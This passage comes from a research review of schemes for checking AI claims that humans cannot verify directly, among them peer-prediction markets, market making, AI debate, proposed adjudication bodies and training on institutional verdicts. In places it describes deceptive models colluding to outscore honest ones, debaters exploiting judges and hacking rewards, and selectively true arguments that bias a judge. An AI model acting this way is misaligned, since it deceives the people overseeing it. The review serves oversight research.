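where p is the previous forecast, q is the forecaster's own and r is the last one. This is the scoring rule of the replication markets, with a probability where the true outcome used to be.

Suppose the previous forecast is 50% and the last one turns out to be 80%. A forecaster who reported 70% earns

0.8 · ln(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.17,

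and one who reported 30% loses about 0.34. The best possible report was 80%, which earns 0.19, and going further to 90% earns only 0.15. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so if everybody gives the same answer, nobody gets paid. A scheme that pays for agreement would reward them all.

The weak point is that the last forecaster has read the earlier reports. Someone who believes 70% might report 90%, hoping to raise the last forecast, because the formula pays more for agreeing on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. Srinivasan and colleagues deal with this by scoring only people who have enough others reporting after them. Suppose an exaggerated report triples the odds that the last forecaster gives the claim. If the other evidence is evenly balanced, this raises the last forecast from 50% to 75%. If the other evidence already makes the odds 999 to 1, the forecast rises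 only from 99.9% to 99.97%, so exaggerating earns almost nothing extra.

The number of later forecasters this takes depends on how finely the evidence varies. By the paper's formula, six are enough if each forecaster gets one of two possible clues and the clue is right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that there are four possible clues, which turn up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time if the claim is true and in the reverse proportions if it is false. The formula then requires 53 later forecasters to guarantee that honesty pays best. With that many, the last forecaster would have enough evidence to be wrong about at most one claim in 1,000. The formula is conservative, so fewer might be enough. Still, the guarantee is strongest when the forecasters could nearly settle the question by pooling what they know, and they may be far from able to do that for a superhuman claim.

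### Shared sources

The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium, which means nobody expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. It rests on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other | People who misunderstand the rules or dislike risk |
| They would all give the same probabilities before seeing their private evidence (a common prior) | Experts from rival schools, or AI models with different training |
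| Different clues lead to different probabilities | Two clues that happen to be worth the same, which the designer can treat as one |
| Clues are independent of each other, given the truth | Shared training data or shared sources |
| Every clue carries some information, and none is decisive | Forecasters who are only guessing |

Shared training data would make it easier for AI models to satisfy the second assumption, since models trained on the same material tend to start from similar beliefs. But it also breaks the fourth assumption, which is a more dangerous effect. Suppose ten models have all relied on one mistaken article about the membrane coating, and each treats it as private evidence that would raise an even chance to 70%. The first model moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. The second treats this change as new evidence, adds its own and reports 84%. After the tenth, the forecast is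 above 99.9%, though the only evidence is still one article. Every scored model makes money because it moved the forecast towards the final one. Human experts who had learned the same mistake from the same textbook could do this too.

Tests of AI judges and forecasters have found that errors in AI models are often highly correlated, so independence could realistically fail. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that it may also fail because forecasters differ in effort and expertise. They did not test the market on people or AI models, and call such tests the most important next step.

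### A bubble with nothing beneath it

An older and simpler design pays traders according to the market's own price at an undisclosed closing time. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) sets out the obvious objection. In an ordinary market, a trader who knows that the price is wrong can bet against it and wait for events to prove them right. A self-resolving market never checks its price against events, so if enough misinformed traders push the price the wrong way, the informed trader has to follow them or lose money. John Maynard Keynes described the stock market as a contest to guess "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and a price formed this way may be unrelated to whether the claim is true.

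Scoring against a randomly chosen last forecaster makes such a bubble harder to start, but doesn't rule it out. If one forecaster in ten wants to promote a claim regardless of the evidence, there is a one in ten chance that one of them will set everybody else's pay. Averaging several late forecasts would help. The market also has a second equilibrium, in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe and earns exactly as much as if they were all honest. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is implausible, and it probably is among people who can't communicate.

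Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams are more optimistic about self-resolving markets than the objection suggests. Traders who want to predict each other need something to coordinate on, and the only thing they can all be sure of sharing is the question. They should therefore take it at face value and bet on what they think is true. Stock prices also depend on what other people will pay, yet they usually respond to how well companies are doing. (Companies pay dividends, though, which gives shares a value that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.)

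Their own experiment had six participants, too few to establish much. A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that self-resolving and ordinary markets were almost equally accurate on average. This is evidence against the bubble objection for ordinary questions. But the comparison required questions with known answers, so it doesn't show what traders would do if nobody knew the answer. With a superhuman claim, traders who take the question at face value may just bet on whatever sounds plausible.

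A trial of scoring people against better forecasters provides similar evidence. Lehmann describes how Ezra Karger, one of the designers of the self-resolving market, and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks in 2021. One group received no reward for accuracy, a second was rewarded based on what happened, and a third was rewarded based on how well they predicted the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and not significantly less accurate than the second. Lehmann notes that participants may have assumed the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have made honesty the obvious strategy. Nobody has a comparable record on superhuman claims. Lehmann found the evidence sparse and weak across all the schemes in the review, and doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science,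 policy or business.

### Peer prediction for language models

AI models at least remove the difficulty of explaining the payments to people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model to predict the answer of a third. The source is the model under test, and the target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert, which may be much weaker than either, estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without and then with the source's answer in view. The source's score is

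ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the source gains ln(2.5), or 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's score is the average over all pairings. In practice, the answers contained several hundred words of reasoning, so the expert was predicting whole passages of text.

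Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who couldn't solve it is unlikely to guess the correct solution.

To test this in training, Qiu and colleagues first reduced the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters scored the answers. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. Having AI judges mark the answers directly restored less accuracy, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

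The second set of experiments measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better with weaker experts. Qiu and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation for this surprising result. An expert that can solve the problem alone barely needs the source's answer, so helpful and misleading sources get similar scores. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions much more.

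A developer would need to be careful about applying this to single claims. In one test of many model combinations, the honest version of a model outscored the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination. The results depend even more on the subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. A report on research findings about membrane coatings requires some reasoning but also depends heavily on remembered facts.

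The choice of expert can also reverse the correlation between scores and correct answers. In another test, it was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The method therefore still needs some ground truth, and a developer would have to assume that the best expert on those questions is also the best on questions that can't be checked.

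### Collusion among reporters

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about honesty. The first shows that when models share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The second shows that without a common prior, honesty is still approximately best if the pool is large and varied enough. The pool may need to be very large. Suppose a question has four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and the models' priors differ by no more than the same factor. The theorem then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to ensure with 95% probability that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The method evidently works with far fewer than the theorem requires, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the result at that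 size.

Both theorems cover only the case where a single model starts to deceive while the rest stay honest. Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when several models deceive together by varying the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest models mostly still scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four were deceivers.

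People do collude when it pays. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann describes, Gao and colleagues had online recruits play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. The players soon settled on untruthful reports that earned more than honest ones, and people who received a flat fee told the truth more often. Collusion was unusually easy in this game because players could see the possible payments and had time to learn each other's habits. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favoured the flat fee.

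AI models may not need to learn each other's habits to coordinate. If a developer uses copies of one model as the participants, and training has taught that model to mislead, the copies will tend to mislead in the same way without communicating. In the experiment that repaired the damaged Llama, three of the four models supplying answers were honest, but a developer who didn't know whether a model was deceptive couldn't arrange an honest majority.

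Shared mistakes are another problem, even without deception. Under the theorems, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not the answer is right. If all the models believe the same falsehood about the coating, a model that reports it is honest by this definition, and its report helps the expert predict what the others will write.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a different procedure, which involves two models and a person. One model, the predictor, estimates what the person will believe at the end. The other, the adversary, earns a reward for writing an argument that moves the person's belief as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor revises its estimate and the adversary tries again, until no further argument would change the person's mind and the estimates stop moving. The developer then keeps the predictor and discards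 the adversary.

For example, the predictor might first estimate that the person will give the coating claim a 70% chance of being true. The adversary points out that the main study used distilled water, and the person drops to 40%. The adversary then cites a second study that used river water, and the person goes back up to 60%. With enough training, the predictor should answer 60% at once, because it has learned how the arguments will affect the person's estimate. This resembles a market in that the predictor posts a price, the adversary profits by moving it, and a stable price means that no profitable argument remains.

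The adversary must care only about its next argument, because otherwise it might release its evidence in small pieces to collect more rewards. Hubinger also suggests letting it question earlier versions of itself, so that it can earn a reward for exposing its own lies. But the finished predictor reports what a person would end up believing, so the procedure would settle on a falsehood if people found false arguments more convincing than true ones, which Hubinger accepts could happen.

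In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this on 16 AI models. The same model played both roles. It gave an answer with a probability, then wrote the strongest argument it could for changing that probability and answered again. It repeated this second step up to ten times, stopping early if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, between the first answer and the last on three of the five sets of questions.

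| Models | Common misconceptions | Everyday reasoning | Judgments of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.7 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The gains varied even within a model family. On common misconceptions, the largest Llama model improved by 17 points and the other three by one point on average. Medium-sized models tended to gain most, perhaps because the smallest couldn't use the arguments and the largest were already right more often. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

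However, no person took part, so the experiment can't show whether the method helps people supervise a model. It compared each model's final answer with its first, and some of the improvement may have come from giving the model more time to think. All the questions had two possible answers, one of which the researchers treated as correct. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both roles would act in good faith, and they acknowledge that the reward for moving the probability could encourage deceptive arguments.

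*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that paying for immediate persuasion can also discourage a model from giving relevant context, even if everything it says is true. In the paper's example, an event has a 10% chance. One fact raises the listener's estimate to 40%, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. Under a logarithmic score, the listener would value the first fact alone at 0.31 and the two together at 0.04, so a model earns far more by leaving out the second.

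Their remedy is to let further copies of the model add information in turn, until adding more would no longer raise a copy's expected reward. The person then values each contribution using everything the copies have said. This extends market making to questions without a yes or no answer, and the first copy does best by making a statement that later copies can't gain by undermining. The number of copies can't be fixed in advance, because a fixed group could collude to maximise its total reward.

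Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that the scheme can still suppress the best answer. Suppose a mistaken rebuttal to a true claim is easy to produce, but answering that rebuttal takes a lot of work. A model that made the claim would lose to the rebuttal, so it does better by not making it. The claim about the coating might be like this if anyone could cast doubt on it by citing one contrary study, and explaining what was wrong with that study took a hundred pages.

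## Proposed bodies and procedures for judging AI statements

Courts, newspapers and scientific journals deal with AI claims alongside their older work. In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed new bodies that would deal only with AI claims, and their design is probably still the most complete. Certifiers would test an AI system before its release, and would need full access to the system and a way to confirm that the developer released the version they had tested. Adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged after release, and would need a record of each statement and its context, as well as the power to impose penalties.

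### Negligent falsehoods

Both bodies would judge whether a statement is a negligent falsehood, meaning that it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard does not depend on what the system believed. Evans and colleagues considered a rule of honesty, under which a system may state only what it believes, but nobody can reliably tell what an AI system believes. The rule could also backfire, because training that rewards a falsehood and forbids the system to contradict its beliefs may produce a system that believes the falsehood.

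A system can always meet the standard by saying it does not know. It can also express an opinion on a disputed question if it makes the doubt clear. An unqualified statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment might count as negligent, but the same view would pass if the system presented it as one reading of contested evidence.

Adjudicators could decide whether a falsehood was negligent by comparing their own assessment with that of a group of benchmark AI systems. The adjudicators would not consider how capable the system that made the statement was, because otherwise a developer could escape blame by releasing a weak one.

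### One statement through the tiers

Because fully investigating a disputed AI statement would be expensive, Evans and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap check that predicts what a full investigation would conclude. Suppose an AI research tool tells an engineer, without any caveat, that a membrane coating loses most of its effect within a year of field use, and the coating's manufacturer challenges the statement. Free software compares the statement with the study the tool cited and estimates a 45% chance that investigators would reject it. This is too uncertain to settle the matter, so a more expensive AI system reads the other studies. If the result is still uncertain, the case goes to a panel of specialists, or to randomly chosen citizens with enough time to learn the subject. The developer and the manufacturer both submit evidence, and the panel publishes its reasons.

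The panel first has to decide what the statement means. Like the benchmark systems, it weights each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way, then scores each reading for accuracy from 0 to 1.

| Reading | Weight | Panel's score | Benchmark systems' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coating loses over half of its extra filtering capacity | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| The coating stops working on most pollutants | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
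| Weighted average | | 0.34 | 0.40 |

If the threshold is 0.5, the statement is a negligent falsehood because both averages are below it. If the benchmark systems had averaged 0.7, the panel would still have judged the statement likely false, but not negligent, because other AI systems of the time would have made the same mistake.

The ruling would be provisional. If a later field study supported the research tool, the adjudicators would change the ruling and, where possible, reverse the penalty. Evans and colleagues suggest a central, subsidised prediction market to help adjudicators notice when the evidence changes. Adjudicators would submit questions relevant to their cases and reconsider a ruling when the price moved. AI systems could also treat the market as a trusted source. The market would be most useful for claims that somebody was going to test.

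Each full investigation also shows whether the less thorough checks predicted its result correctly, so their designers can improve them. But if only uncertain cases reach the panel, nobody discovers when the software was confident and wrong. The panel would also need to investigate a random sample of the cases in which the software was confident. Software trained to predict the panel's findings will also reproduce the panel's mistakes.

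### When a penalty deters

Evans and colleagues warn that breaking the rules must cost more than following them, since otherwise the standard mainly burdens honest developers. Suppose a false statement gains the developer an amount G compared with a true one. Adjudicators audit a share a of all statements, catch a share c of the false ones they audit, and impose a penalty P for each. On average, the falsehood does not pay if

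a · c · P > G.

If auditors check 1% of statements and catch 60% of the false ones they check, a false statement has a 0.6% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed about 167 times the gain from the falsehood to deter it. This is manageable if the gain is small. A falsehood worth ten cents would require a fine of about $17. If software could audit every statement with the same catch rate, a fine of 17 cents would be enough.

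For superhuman claims, the catch rate may be close to zero. At 1%, with the same share of audits, the fine would have to exceed 10,000 times the gain, and at zero no fine would be large enough. Very large fines also cause trouble of their own, because adjudicators sometimes punish true statements. If they wrongly reject a share f of the true statements they audit, the condition becomes

a · (c − f) · P > G.

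If the adjudicators catch 6% of false claims on a difficult subject and wrongly reject 5% of true ones, the fine must again exceed 10,000 times the gain from a false claim. The average fine for a true statement would then be at least five times that gain, so a sensible developer would stop its model from saying anything about the subject. If the two rates are equal, as they would be if the adjudicators were guessing, no fine gives the developer a reason to prefer the truth.

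Evans and colleagues accept that evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the system they are judging. When evaluators don't, they propose checking how the developer trained the system, or having trusted AI systems judge untrusted ones. Both require methods of training truthful AI that don't depend on people checking each statement, and Evans and colleagues regarded finding such methods as an unsolved research problem.

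### The science court

In 1967, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later named the science court, for cases where experts disagreed about facts that governments needed for their decisions, such as the risks of nuclear power. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz distrusted committees of scientific advisers because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability. He wanted to separate factual questions from political and moral ones, and to keep the people who argued for a claim from also judging it.

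A task force under President Gerald Ford worked out a procedure for a science court in 1976. Under the plan, summarized in *Science Court Experiment*, scientists on each side would present their evidence and face a form of cross-examination. The judges would have scientific training but no involvement in the field. The judges' conclusions would be valid only until new evidence arose. The sociologist Mazur, a member of the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* (1993) that it also wanted both sides to list the relevant facts they agreed on before they argued about the rest.

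About 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of the major American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Within days, Jimmy Carter replaced Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Critics had also attacked the idea as authoritarian, and Jurs quotes one description of it as "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". A proposal to use a science court in a dispute over a Minnesota power line was never carried out. *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* reports that the Department of Energy used a similar procedure in 1977 to evaluate designs for nuclear fusion. But the science court itself failed for political reasons before anyone ran the full trial that could have shown whether it worked.

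Smaller trials at universities suggest some answers. Mazur refereed the early stages of one about the health effects of power lines. The scientists on the two sides had been in the dispute for three years and had testified at the same hearings, but had never discussed their disagreements directly. When they exchanged lists of factual claims, one side found that it had misunderstood the other, and rewording the claims resolved some disagreements. In this and similar trials, nobody could resolve the few disagreements that remained, usually because the data did not exist. Mazur concluded that a science court probably doesn't need judges, since they would have to answer that nobody knows, and that the lists of agreed and disputed facts would be more useful.

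Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political argument always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. A developer whose model people already trust would have as little to gain from a hearing, so a science court for AI claims would probably need the power to compel developers to appear.

In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk raises the more basic objection that people can't debate the science separately from the policy it will serve. She proposes a version of the science court that includes citizens. Mazur reports that separating facts from policy was never a serious problem in the trials. For example, whether chemicals from a waste site had made the neighbours ill was a different question from what the government should do for them.

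### AI debate

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI models take the place of the opposing experts. Two equally capable models argue over several rounds before a judge, which is either a person or a weaker model. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

An opponent can help a judge who doesn't know where to look for errors. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a person who questions a single model and rejects its claim as soon as one check fails. By their reasoning, if one sentence in a 100-sentence AI report is false, 20 checks, each of a sentence picked at random from the whole report, find the error only 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰), even if the person never makes a mistake. If the person judges true sentences correctly 97% of the time, an entirely true report passes all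 20 checks only 54% of the time. An opponent that knows which sentence is false can point to it, so the judge has to check only that sentence. Some later versions of debate apply this to long calculations. One model commits to an estimate for every step, the other can challenge any of them, and the judge checks only the challenged step.

Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps people answer questions about a text they can't read in full. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a single adviser, who sometimes argued for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that people were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between AI models, compared with 60% without help. In the two successful experiments,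 only the debaters could read the text. Carro and colleagues note in their review of this research that when debaters have no such advantage, debate has not consistently done better than letting the judge answer directly.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser was most harmful when it argued against a judge's correct initial answer, and about half of these judges changed their minds. Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The average squared error of their stated confidence was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a single adviser,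 worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, also suggests a way to use debate in a tiered system. Adjudicators could accept confident verdicts and send the others to a higher tier. Participants who had read a debate on the question they were judging were right in 61.3% of their judgments, and in 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. However, only 27.6% of judgments were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

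Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model would be much cheaper, but it doesn't reliably work. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026) offers a plausible explanation, based on tests with programming and logic problems. Debate helped only when the critic model was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticisms instead of believing them. A developer could test for both conditions in advance. A single critique provided most of the benefit, so later rounds may not be worth running.

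Mazur's idea of replacing judges with a search for agreement also has an AI counterpart. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3% on average but slightly worsened those of two stronger judges. An agreed account was apparently easier for the weakest judge to check than two skilful arguments. But two models with the same blind spot could agree on a falsehood.

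Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model trained with a critic was less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in the judge's scoring than one given ordinary training on AI feedback. But Carro and colleagues cite another experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge even as their accuracy in mathematics improved.

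A debate can mislead the judge about something else even when nobody lies and the right side wins. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many true arguments that would win, and can choose the ones that also serve another purpose. In a debate about whether membrane coatings wear out, for example, a model could take all its examples of failure from one manufacturer's filters. The judge would correctly conclude that coatings wear out, but might also come to distrust that manufacturer without good reason.

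Holland and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of the step-by-step version of debate. The judge tolerates small errors in each estimate, so a debater can bias every estimate slightly without losing. Each biased estimate conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest having the opponent also look for estimates that lean the same way over many rounds, which limits this particular strategy. They did not test human judges, so it is unclear how much selective honesty would influence people.

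A ban on negligent falsehoods wouldn't prevent this, since every statement in such a debate is true. Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether the user would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. A false answer could be a negligent falsehood. But these questions help only if the user thinks to ask them and someone can find out whether the answers were true.

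### Notes and track records across the web

Adjudication and debate both examine one dispute at a time. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes tools that would work on almost everything people read. One of them would extend X's Community Notes to the whole web. AI models would write the notes, and the reader's browser would display them beside doubtful claims. A classifier would predict which notes a large consensus of readers would find helpful, so notes could appear before readers rated them.

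Forethought estimates that covering a short post would cost one to ten cents. This is cheap for a post with thousands of readers, but most chatbot answers have only one. The classifier would also share the main weakness of the ratings on X, because it predicts approval rather than truth.

Another tool would compile track records for public figures and organisations. It would sample their past statements and use AI to compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with later actions. A record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Forethought expects the main difficulties to be getting people to use and trust the ratings, and avoiding lawsuits from those who score badly. It suggests publishing the whole method. On controversial subjects, readers could choose which sources to trust, but two readers might then see opposite ratings of the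 same person.

Track records may work better for AI models than for people, because millions of people use the same model and one record can serve them all. If 25 out of 500 randomly sampled statements turned out to be false, the model's error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. However, the sample can include only statements that somebody can check, and the model might be much less reliable on the others.

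Some of these designs already exist in part. AI models write large numbers of notes on X, and Forethought mentions early prototypes of track-record tools. Debate is still mostly experimental, and no public body seems to certify AI models as truthful or to punish negligent falsehoods as such.

### Capture and frozen consensus

An official body that decides what AI models may say could become a tool of censorship. Evans and colleagues compare the worst case to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic adjudicators, whose early rulings would guide later ones. The bias might last longer if the body relied on AI systems that it had certified as truthful. The rules might also spread to human speech, for example if people came to expect a certified AI assistant to confirm whatever someone said.

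An honest body could do similar damage by treating the current consensus as final. In March 2020, the World Health Organization announced that COVID-19 was not airborne. A body that relied on that statement would have penalised an AI model for correctly saying it was airborne.

Evans and colleagues reply that an AI system should be free to make almost any claim with a suitable caveat. It could say that COVID-19 spreads through the air and add that health authorities disagree. Rulings should depend more on evidence than on precedent, so that new findings can overturn them. These rules would protect unpopular truths if the adjudicator is honest, but a captured adjudicator could reject every caveat. Caveats may also fail to protect users from a very persuasive system, so Evans and colleagues suggest that such a system might have to state the consensus view whenever it makes a claim that contradicts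 it.

They also suggest having several evaluation bodies, or a decentralised one like Wikipedia, while admitting that more bodies mean more chances for someone to capture one of them. If each of five bodies independently had a 10% chance of being captured, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was captured but only a 0.9% chance that a majority were. Several bodies are therefore much safer than one if a penalty requires a majority, but more dangerous if any one of them can impose it alone. The calculation assumes that no single government or company appoints or pays for all five.

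## Training AI models on the verdicts of institutions

A ruling on one AI statement does not change the model that made it, but a developer can train the model on an institution's verdicts. The method is the same as in RLHF, with the verdicts in place of raters' scores. A second model, the predictor, learns from past verdicts, such as ratings of notes or journals' decisions, and its scores for new claims are the reward signal.

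Developers need the predictor because training uses far more verdicts than an institution can supply. If a training run scored 100,000 claims, checking them at 25 minutes each, the average for Huang and colleagues' specialists, would take about 41,700 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. A predictor can score a claim in seconds, even one that no institution would have examined.

But a predictor uses only the text and the patterns in earlier verdicts. It doesn't gather new evidence, whereas Carreyrou exposed Theranos by finding former employees, and SCORE's teams ran new experiments. A predictor would have had little basis for flagging Theranos's claims, which probably read much like those of companies with working products.

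The result also depends on what the verdicts measure. Developers have so far rewarded approval, attention and, in forecasting, what actually happened.

### Rewarding approval

In June 2025, Li and colleagues proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback" for Community Notes. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would respond to a draft note, and X's formula would combine these predictions into an expected quality score, which would be the reward. Predicting each type of rater's response separately preserves bridging. Li and colleagues expected a model that only maximised this score to settle on one bland, inoffensive style, so they suggested also rewarding novel notes.

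X now trains a model on similar data. Its Community Writer, which wrote about half of the notes shown in June 2026, uses a version of Grok that Miller and colleagues call CN Grok. They trained it further on Notes data to produce notes that people would find helpful. The system takes up to three drafts and keeps the one that ClaimOpinion, the model that predicts helpfulness, scores highest. Another customised Grok model then blocks drafts that it predicts raters will reject. A further filter compares each draft with the system's 100 latest approved notes and 100 latest failures.

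Most parts of this system predict approval. The main exception is a filter that compares screenshots of posts containing pictures or video with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph is old, the source must contain the same photograph.

### Rewarding attention

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the same name, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for a method that rewards ideas likely to be cited. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had clearly more citations. They trained a judge model to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best version was right on 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training.

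They then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator. Given a well-cited paper, the generator proposes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its rivals it beats, so an idea that beats six of seven earns 0.86. A panel of three other AI models preferred the trained generator's idea to the untrained version's for 81.5% of the test papers.

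Citations probably explain only a small part of that result. When the researchers used a judge with no citation training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. An even contest would be 50%, so about three quarters of the improvement did not require citation data. The generator may mostly have learned to write ideas that AI judges rate highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested the ideas by experiment, so it is unclear whether any would work.

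A model that predicted citations perfectly would still reward papers for attention rather than truth. The retracted paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism had more than 1,400 citations by Houghton's count, so a judge trained on citation counts would rate it very highly.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to build up and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They trained models on journals' decisions instead. Each model read a short description of a study and predicted which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, the best model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for a majority vote of editors and editorial board members (excluding ties) and 25% for guessing.

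The researchers removed the methods and results from the descriptions, so the models predicted the verdicts with no information about whether the findings were right. Gong and colleagues, who describe journal tier as a proxy for quality, want to decide which untested ideas deserve attention. The setup suits that purpose but would be close to useless for rewarding factual accuracy.

### Rewarding outcomes

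In forecasting, the developer can do without a predictor, because events eventually supply the verdict. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and another 100,000 that software had generated. The reward was

−(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Without the minus sign, this is the Brier score, the same squared error that the Center for Open Science used in its forecasting competition. Like the scoring rule in the replication markets, it pays best on average for reporting the true probability.

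A common training method called GRPO can undermine this incentive. It compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose an event is 90% likely, and one attempt says 90% and another 100%. The second attempt scores 0.01 more than the first if the event happens and 0.19 less if it doesn't, so it is worse on average. But after the division, the gain of 0.01 counts as much as the loss of 0.19. Since the second attempt scores higher nine times out of ten, training pushes the model towards 100%. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained this way were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share in those two tenths fell to 7.9%.

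Waiting for events is slow, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, made forecasting questions from old news. A model can be asked to predict events that have already happened, as long as they happened after its training data ends. The researchers turned about 248,000 articles into 52,183 questions with known answers. Some draft questions gave away the answer, and a model trained without fixing this got worse at forecasting. The answers come from newspapers, so a reporting error can lead to a wrong reward.

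*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the model to do its own research. The model searched a news archive and forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates, using only the articles available by each date. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Test | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
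| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |
| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | 0.612 | 0.528 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.497 |

Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores are not comparable with those in the first row. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50 by their method and 0.25 by the method used in the first row.

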